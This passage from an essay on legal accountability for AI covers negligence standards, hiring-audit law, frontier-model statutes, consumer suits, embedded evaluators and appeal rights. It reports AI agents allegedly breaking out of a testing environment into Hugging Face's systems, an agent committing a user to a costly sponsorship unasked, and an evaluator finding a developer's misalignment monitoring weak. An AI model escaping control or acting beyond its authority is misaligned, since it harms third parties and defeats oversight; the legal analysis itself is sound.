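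A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026 gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. But most of the law concerns intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The defence therefore has little to do with ordinary carelessness, and it does not decide an injured person's negligence claim.

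The European Union's AI Act creates a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators presume that a high-risk system built to certain technical standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover. Standards bodies write the standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. Nobody can rely on the presumption until the Commission has published the reference. A provider may meet the requirements in another way, but has to show that it did. Partly because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The presumption concerns only compliance with the Act, so a patient's claim for compensation raises a separate question.

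### Should following a standard protect a company?

One argument for safe harbours is that verdicts are hard to predict. A small company can't easily work out what a jury will think of its testing three years from now, but it can follow a published framework and keep the records. If doing so also protects companies in court, more of them may adopt the framework, including those that would otherwise do very little. Ohio took this approach to data security in 2018. Companies there that maintain a security programme in line with a recognised framework, such as NIST's, have a defence against negligence claims over data breaches.

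A minimum standard can become a maximum in practice. Suppose a statute fully protected any hospital whose screening program met the 94% specification. The $1 million review would no longer help the hospital in court, so its managers would have one less reason to pay for it. If they decided against it, 400 more people would get wrong results each year than under the Hand formula, and they would have no claim against anyone for carelessness.

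The NIST framework is a particularly poor basis for a full defence, because a company could set a high risk tolerance, follow the framework and then rely on its compliance in court. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined would be no better, because their commitments are vague.

Industry also influences the standards that others write. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) warns that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they gain a lot from favourable rules while the costs are spread across everyone else. He also expects agencies to fall behind, because rules take so long to revise that they can outlast the technology they were written for. He objects to technology-specific law in general and would rather leave AI to the ordinary law of torts, contracts and fraud. If he is right about who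 shapes the rules, a safe harbour is especially valuable for a large company to influence, because it turns the company's preferred practice into a defence.

Ordinary tort law is also slow, because judges can correct a lax practice only after it has hurt someone who has the evidence and money to sue. The tug owners' custom lasted until barges sank. A rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise. It rewards a company for following the standard but, unlike a complete defence, still lets an injured person prove that the standard was too low, as the cargo owners in effect did with the tug owners' custom.

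### Proposals for a standard specific to AI

Legislators and scholars have also tried to define reasonable care for AI developers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Like Colorado's repealed duty, the bill would have left courts to work out much of what "reasonable" means.

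Yao would define it through features of the product. One of the incidents behind the proposal involved Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers would have to design agents that

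- describe any irreversible, legally consequential or financially significant action, or one that affects third parties, and wait for the user to confirm it;
- show sources and uncertainty when a person may rely on their advice;
- check during long tasks that they are still pursuing the user's goal;
- keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

A judge can see whether a confirmation step exists without knowing much about machine learning, which is an advantage over asking whether a model's output was reasonable. The fourth requirement would also help claimants, who rarely have access to a developer's records. If the logs were missing, a court could draw an inference against whoever controlled them. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can already ask for permission before they run commands or reach the network, but Yao points out that those checks are about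 technical risk, and an agent also needs to stop before it signs a contract.

But a feature may not work in practice. A user who gets forty confirmation requests a day may approve them all unread, and a developer could then point to those approvals. Yao partly anticipates this by asking for specific warnings, and would not let a general permission to "send replies autonomously" cover a defamatory message. Courts would still have to look at how people use the confirmation step, or the list would become another standard that a developer can meet on paper.

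Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would give courts more freedom. After a harm, a court would examine the AI system's behaviour and design, treating its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care, its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, and its predictions as a proxy for foresight. The system would not become a legal person. The evidence would help the court trace fault to the people who built, adapted or used the system. A court could therefore criticise the lack of a safeguard even if nobody had put it on a list, but developers would know less beforehand about what the court might expect.

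Neither proposal solves the problem of harm that occurs even when everyone is careful. Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The last 200 patients in the screening example are harmed despite reasonable care, as is anyone injured by an agent that has all of Yao's features.

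### California's case against OpenAI

A break-in by AI agents has already led to a lawsuit, though not one for negligence. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which agents running on its experimental models broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices.

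Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, had broken its internal policies, and had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

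The allegations would fit a negligence claim quite well. If Hugging Face sued, it could use the alleged foreseeability to argue duty and causation, and the broken policies as evidence of breach. It would also have to prove its own losses, whereas Bonta doesn't have to build his case around one victim's losses. He also argues that OpenAI misled people by publishing assurances that it kept experimental models under strict control and constant watch. Because a safety promise can become the basis of a deception claim, companies have a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them. Another California law, SB 53, limits how far they can retreat from making promises by imposing duties on the most advanced developers concerning safety frameworks and incident reports.

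An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident. The first point would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find that every lab had been careless even if they had all tested their models in the same way. Evidence that no lab knew how to contain such agents would help OpenAI more, although Bonta could answer that, in that case, OpenAI should not have run the tests.

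Florida's attorney general has pleaded negligence directly, in an earlier suit over ChatGPT that also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, two of the ten counts are for negligence, two are for product liability, and the rest are mostly about deception. If the negligence counts survive, Florida will have to argue about what reasonable care required of a chatbot's maker.

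In California, much will depend on OpenAI's records of its tests. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If Bonta is right, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to find out whether the company followed its own policies.

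## Who checks compliance and what they can impose

To enforce a standard, somebody has to see what the organisation did, compare it with the standard, have the authority to act, and impose a consequence that matters to the organisation. In the restaurant kitchen, an inspector who must book his visits a week ahead will never see the rice on the counter. If he does see it but the rules don't mention rice, he has only his opinion against the owner's. A neighbour who knows the rules can complain but can't close the kitchen. And if the fine is $5, the owner can keep leaving the rice out and pay the fine every day.

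Enforcement often fails for algorithmic systems because nobody outside the organisation can see what it did. Researchers can test a search engine or a social network by opening accounts and recording what appears, although companies including Spotify and Meta have threatened some researchers with legal action. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) point out in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* that software for hiring, banking or immigration is much harder to test, because outsiders usually can't get access to it or its data.

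Serious consequences are uncommon even when a failure becomes public. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 reported AI incidents, mostly with the help of a language model. Those responsible made a statement in 51% of cases, but a product or feature came off the market in only 4%. The incidents came mainly from news reports, so the count misses changes that companies made quietly.

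### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City tried to make the use of hiring software visible. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it;
- post a summary of the results on its website;
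- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 of the men and 42 of the women to the next round. The impact ratio for women is

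0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone can't prove illegal discrimination or rule it out.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers do not have to take any specific action because of an audit's results, though other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men therefore complies with Local Law 144 if it commissions the audit, posts the summary and sends the notices.

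The posted figures can also miss bias. In the example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and 15 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 57 of 150 women (38%), and the ratio falls to 0.76. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing data could often conceal ratios below 0.8 in this way. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this count, because men and women can reach the top half at equal rates but the top 5% at very different rates.

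The city also left auditors a lot of choice. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that its rules mostly leave open how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors don't need the city's approval, but they can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

Employers have even more discretion, because they decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a tool's score slightly more weight than the interview therefore needs an audit, while another company using the same software doesn't if it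 weighs the two equally. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge a company's decision about whether it is covered.

### What a missing audit can mean

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Only 11 had posted both. The results were similar for the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

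These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. Some of the 373 employers without an audit may have used no such tool, or given its output too little weight for the law to cover it. Others may have broken the law by using a tool without knowing the law existed, using one while still looking for an auditor, or not publishing an audit they had paid for. Some may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' follow-up emails, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

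If only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, all 18 met the posting requirement, but if 300 did, 282 broke it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. The students also searched mainly among employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of compliance across the city, but it is good evidence that a determined applicant will seldom find an audit.

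The audits that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In interviews for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but given the auditors' accounts, selective posting seems the most likely explanation for why so few posted ratios were below 0.8.

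A longer search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one, so it is hard to follow one tool over time.

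Employers can have good financial reasons to hide a bad result. Under the penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York, a first violation costs $375, a second $1,350 and each later one $1,500. The text of the law on intro.nyc treats each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, so a full year of it could cost $546,225. But if an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is only about $5,500. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could give applicants or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case, and no safe harbour protects an employer that discloses it.

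### How the city enforced the law

The city has relied mostly on complaints, and it asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received. An applicant whose employer sent no notice may not know that a tool was involved, so the law makes it hardest to complain about the employers that disclose the least.

Complaints that people did make could easily get lost. The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer, and that the department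 received very few real complaints. The low number is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers broke the law.

The department also missed problems in the documents it reviewed. Its staff found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies with posted audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. As Timko and Schmidt explain, these concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company had posted the results. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but made little use of either.

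The 17 were potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated. Still, all 32 companies had posted something, so they were probably among the more compliant employers. The comparison doesn't cover employers that posted nothing, whose violations are hardest to find because of null compliance.

Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded the law did allow proactive enforcement, and that the department rarely used it. The department blamed limited resources and denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate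 all the potential violations the auditors had found.

A new commissioner, Sam Levine, may change this. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. Levine can issue subpoenas, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More investigators could help the department check how much weight an employer actually gives a score. But they couldn't penalise an employer under Local Law 144 for a bad result that it had properly posted.

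### When a procedure passes for compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law and called the pattern she found symbolic compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another. Some of these reduced discrimination, though some did very little. Judges first cited the procedures, then treated them as relevant evidence. Eventually judges accepted the procedures as signs of fair treatment without checking whether they worked, which in effect let employers help define what the law required of them.

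*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this account against 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges deferred to such procedures more often over time. The Supreme Court also gave procedures formal weight in two sexual harassment cases in 1998. It held that an employer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker had unreasonably failed to use the help on offer. The defence is unavailable when a supervisor's harassment leads to a dismissal or a similar official action. Still, the rulings gave employers with a complaints policy a strong argument, though workers may have had good reasons to distrust the policy.

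Local Law 144 could go the same way. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when it took effect, some news outlets reported that companies now had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law required no such proof, but an employer could still benefit from the impression that it did. Xiao and colleagues mention ways to avoid the law, such as adding a human reviewer who changes very little. The department missed most of the potential violations, which fits Edelman's account, since its staff seem to have accepted documents that had the right form. But lack of time and expertise would explain the failure equally well, and nobody has yet shown that courts treat a posted audit as proof of fair hiring.

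Wright and colleagues themselves defend such laws. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, they argue that disclosure rules are useful mainly because organisations learn how to comply with them. To commission an audit, an employer has to find out what its tool does, record the outcomes and discuss whether it needs the tool. One employer told them it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Stopping could reduce bias in the software's decisions, but applicants would be worse off if the human recruiters who took over were more biased.

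The Comptroller's review also supports the reply. His auditors could find 17 potential violations only because employers had posted audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled into lists. Imperfect records gave a better-equipped reviewer something to examine two years later. Edelman worries that later reviewers may instead treat the existence of the records as a reason to stop looking. A requirement to publish can lead to either outcome, so a law like this needs somebody with the time and skill to read what employers publish.

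### Binding developers to their own frameworks

California and New York have made companies' own safety frameworks legally binding for the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

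SB 53 gives the state several ways to learn what a developer has done:

- The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law.

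The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. An outsider like the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, can therefore ask the state to act as well as complain in public.

SB 53 avoids one of the main weaknesses of Local Law 144. Its scope depends on computing power and revenue, so a developer can't exempt itself by describing its internal decisions differently. Nobody publishes a full list of training runs, but only a few companies are large enough to qualify, and most of them are well known. A missing framework is therefore much stronger evidence of a violation than a missing hiring audit.

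A more serious weakness of both laws is that neither sets a minimum for the result. SB 53 tells developers what topics to cover but largely leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. Commitments as vague as "may consider" give the attorney general little to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, although it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, which helps critics. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. That may be enough to get a company to file a report on time, but probably not to make it delay a profitable model by several months.

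New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. GLACIS, a compliance vendor, gives its effective date as January 2027 and lists the same $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. If the office hires people who can assess a risk report, New York may avoid the problem with Local Law 144, where the city lacked staff who could properly read the documents it had.

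### Suing over safety claims

Consumer protection law lets officials hold a company to its own advertising and public statements. In a deception case, they need only show that the company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. They don't have to establish what careful development would have looked like.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The states will have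 to prove both what the company led people to believe and how the product behaved.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is conducting a wider inquiry. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that by the end of October it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). In an inquiry, the FTC can compel people to produce internal documents and answer questions under oath, which neither a job applicant nor an academic researcher can do. The inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law.

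The FTC's power to punish is weaker than its power to investigate. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of getting refunds for consumers. It usually relies on an order, which the company often agrees to and which often lasts 20 years. The order can require a security programme, outside assessments or the deletion of data, and each later violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for the first violation. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

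Deception law works best on a specific claim. If a company says that it monitors every test of its most dangerous models, an investigator can look for a test that nobody monitored. A claim that the company "takes safety seriously" is too vague to disprove. The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair without relying on a promise, but then it has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong, and limited staff and changing political priorities affect which cases officials pursue.

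### Evaluators inside the companies

A third approach puts outside experts inside a company before any lawsuit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, access like its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

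OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. OpenAI has given this kind of role to more organisations than Anthropic has, but an evaluator whose scope covers only one safeguard can't tell the public whether the company neglected another.

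METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on October 20, 2026, shows what an evaluator can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. This reason is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

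METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR needed material that the public couldn't see, whereas the Comptroller's auditors could work from documents that employers had already posted.

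Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can't fine Anthropic, stop a release or order a change to a model. It can question the company's staff, form a judgement and publish it, which may embarrass the company or alarm its customers. This can be enough for accountability in Bovens's terms, because he counts bad publicity as a consequence. But Anthropic has chosen its evaluator and agreed the terms, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to give anyone this much access.

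Officials can act on METR's findings in ways that METR can't. If an evaluator reports that a company's monitoring is weaker than its public statements implied, an attorney general has a reason to issue a subpoena and a specific claim to test. That prospect could make companies less willing to give evaluators access, much as employers avoid posting bad hiring audits. A legal duty to provide access would remove that choice. No such duty exists yet, and if METR decided next year that the risk from Anthropic's models was no longer low, the company could still release its next model unless the release broke its own framework or another law.

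## How affected people challenge a system and what they obtain

People harmed by a system usually can't ask the company's staff to explain a decision, as METR's evaluators can at Anthropic, and they may not know that software was involved. Suppose a lender's program refuses a woman a loan because it has matched her to the debt of someone with the same name. To get the refusal reversed, she first has to find out that a program scored her. She then needs reasons specific enough to lead her to the other person's debt, and evidence that the debt isn't hers. She also needs to reach somebody with a duty to hear her case and the power to change the result, rather than a helpline worker who can only read out her score.

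People are often not notified that an algorithmic system is being used, even when the decision-maker is a government. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

Appeal procedures mostly deal with single decisions, so people who object to a rule or to the use of a system often have to look for another forum. If a loan applicant wins an appeal, the lender corrects her file and leaves its program unchanged. That is enough if the mistake affected only her. But if the program marks down anyone who has moved house three times in five years, and she has, then her file contains no error and the program is working as specified. She has to challenge the rule itself, which affects every applicant. Another applicant might accept that the program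 is accurate but object to the lender using it at all, perhaps because it draws on records of what people buy.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers several of the woman's needs. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The woman can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

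The word "solely" leaves a gap like the one in New York City's hiring law for employers who say that a score only informed their judgement. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

In February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful information" requires in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's credit as too weak. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, but telling the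 customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

An explanation of this kind would help the woman with the wrong debt on her file. If the lender told her that it would have approved the loan without the debt, she would know what to dispute. An explanation that cited the three house moves would help her much less. She could still contest the decision, but the GDPR doesn't settle whether counting house moves is fair, and an employee who reviewed her case could apply the same rule again.

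Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on a system's output. It applies to most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring and hiring. Anyone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives them no right to have the decision changed.

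Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to as late as December 2027 for the uses on the list, but did not propose changing the date for Article 86. Until the classification rules apply, a company could argue that no system falls within Article 86.

### Why American courts turn many claims away

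*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the GDPR with US law, which gives people no general way to go to court for an explanation of an automated decision. In the Netherlands, ride-hailing drivers used the GDPR to make Uber and Ola disclose data about their work and the logic behind its use. American drivers would first have had to show that the lack of an explanation had injured them.

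A claimant must have standing before a federal court will consider the merits of her case. This means she must show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court said that the injury must be "concrete and particularized", and actual or imminent. In 2013 it held that fear of future surveillance was too speculative to qualify. In 2016 it added that a company's breach of a legal procedure is not an injury by itself. A job applicant whom a program screened out may be unable to show that she would otherwise have got the job. When a system makes many people slightly worse off, each may have too little harm to show.

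Claimants also need documents that the company holds. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators alleged that YouTube's moderation software had restricted their videos because of their race. As evidence of bias, they cited complaints about Google's filtering tools by Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead the company's ethics research. The judge said the court had no way of knowing whether YouTube used the same tools. The creators couldn't show that it did, because YouTube had no duty to publish how its moderation worked. American claimants can usually demand a company's internal records only after a judge has let the case proceed, but they may need those records to persuade the judge to do so.

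Even with the records, a claimant usually needs an expert to interpret them, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear that expert. Judges consider whether other researchers have tested and reviewed the expert's method, how often it produces errors, and whether the field generally accepts it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure algorithmic harm, which gives the company grounds to ask the judge to exclude the evidence.

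Metcalf and colleagues also argue that courts deal with individuals, while the harm often begins with data about a whole population. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match, could sue over his own arrest, but he had no legal way to make the police reject a system over the data used to train it. Still, an individual suit can protect people who never sued. Williams's case ended in 2024 with a settlement that restricted how Detroit police may use facial recognition.

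The paper's proposed solution comes from environmental law. A 1969 American statute requires developers of certain projects to study the environmental effects before they get a permit. Opponents can then sue the agency that accepted the study, arguing that the study ignored an effect or used poor methods. They don't have to prove that the developer has already injured them, and the court mainly decides whether the agency followed the proper procedure. If developers of algorithmic systems had to submit similar studies to an agency, the people affected could challenge the agency for accepting a bad one. This procedural right would protect interests that courts have been slow to recognise directly.

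This would widen access to court, though perhaps by less than the paper suggests. People who sue over an environmental study still need a concrete personal stake, such as living beside the proposed dam. Someone who might one day apply for a job through a hiring program has a weaker claim. Congress could create the procedure, but it can't abolish the constitutional requirement of an injury. State courts have their own rules on standing, and some are more open. A successful challenger would get a better study, and perhaps a better system, but no compensation.

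### What Australia's guidance said and what Robodebt did

Australian welfare recipients could appeal to a free, informal tribunal that could cancel debts. Their government also had long-standing written guidance on automated decisions. Neither prevented Robodebt, a scheme that from 2015 to 2019 demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it.

The guidance dates from 2004. That year, according to *Computer says no* (2017), the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, became one of the first of its kind to study automated official decisions. It set out 27 principles for keeping such decisions consistent with administrative law. A group of agencies turned these principles into a practical guide in 2007. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2019) updated that guide while Robodebt was still running.

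Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with their annual earnings in tax records. But the law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Where officials had no fortnightly figures, the program divided the year's earnings evenly across fortnights. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without regular full-time hours.

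Take a student who earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed a benefit for the other half. Suppose the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were different.) She earned nothing while she was claiming, so the full A$500 was correct. But her A$16,900 for the year, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to A$650 a fortnight. On that figure, her benefit should have been

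500 − 0.5 × (650 − 100) = A$225

The program would conclude that the government had overpaid her by A$275 in each of 13 fortnights, and would demand A$3,575. She owed nothing.

An average can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so the government had no evidence for these debts. But it left people to disprove them, which could mean finding old payslips from an employer that had since closed. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives both the missing evidence and the reversed burden of proof as reasons the scheme was unlawful.

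According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, a memo that the social services minister signed in February 2015 mentioned that averaging might require a change in the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet mentioned neither the plan to use averaging nor any legal obstacle. Better-written guidance would hardly have helped, because the people preparing the scheme already had reason to doubt that it was legal and left this out of the proposal.

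### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. Other tribunal members reached the same conclusion. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that 431 cases went against averaged debts, while a minister's answer in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives 424.

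Each ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind the government in other cases. The tribunal did not normally publish rulings at this first level. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal to the second level, where the public could have read the cases. The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the senior official in charge of internal reviews admitted never having read an important 2017 decision.

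Carney calculates that only about one wrong debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The scheme raised 794,000 debts in a little over four years, so it created more debts on an average working day than the tribunal overturned over the whole scheme. People had to go through an internal review before they could appeal, and many probably paid because they assumed the government's figures were right.

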